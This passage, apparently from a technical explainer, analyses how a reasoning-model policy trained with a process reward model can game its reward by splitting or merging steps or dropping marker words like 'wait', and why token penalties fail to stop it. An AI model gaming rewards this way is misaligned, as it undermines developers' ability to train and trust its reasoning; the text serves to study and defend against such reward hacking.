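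The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty that lowers the reward for correct answers containing words such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm", which tend to mark reasoning. These words are easy to count, but the policy could drop them and keep the reasoning, so the token count should be tracked too.

### Why a token limit doesn't stop splitting or merging

Suppose a PRM gives every step of a 400-token response a score of 0.9, and the reward is the sum of the scores. With four steps of 100 tokens, the reward is 3.6. If the policy divides the same text into twenty steps of 20 tokens and the scores stay the same, the reward rises to 18. A token limit treats the two versions alike. A per-token penalty would differ between them only by the extra line breaks, so the penalty on each line break would have to exceed 0.9, the score of each new step, to discourage splitting. A penalty that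 high would outweigh the reward for almost any reasoning.

Merging is even harder to prevent with a token penalty, because it saves tokens. When Rahman and colleagues' policy put a whole solution between one pair of tags, it no longer had to write the other tags, so a token penalty would have slightly increased its reward for merging.

*Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (2025) penalises the number of segments instead of the number of tokens, after finding that the two rise together in several reasoning models. Under that penalty, splitting increases the total reward only if each new segment adds more reward than the penalty removes. But if the policy can influence the boundaries, it can avoid the penalty by merging segments without writing less. The correlation was measured in models whose training did not reward merging, so a developer would need to check it again during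 training.

The incentive to split or merge comes from the rule that turns segment scores into a reward or from the way the program draws the boundaries, so it has to be fixed there. Clip, Delta and credit based on the minimum limit how much reward extra steps can add, and boundaries that the policy can't move prevent it from splitting or merging at all. The unrewarded stretch in VPPO is measured in tokens, but even that leaves some gain from splitting. A token limit is still useful with any of these methods because it caps the compute a response uses and how much padding it can contain.
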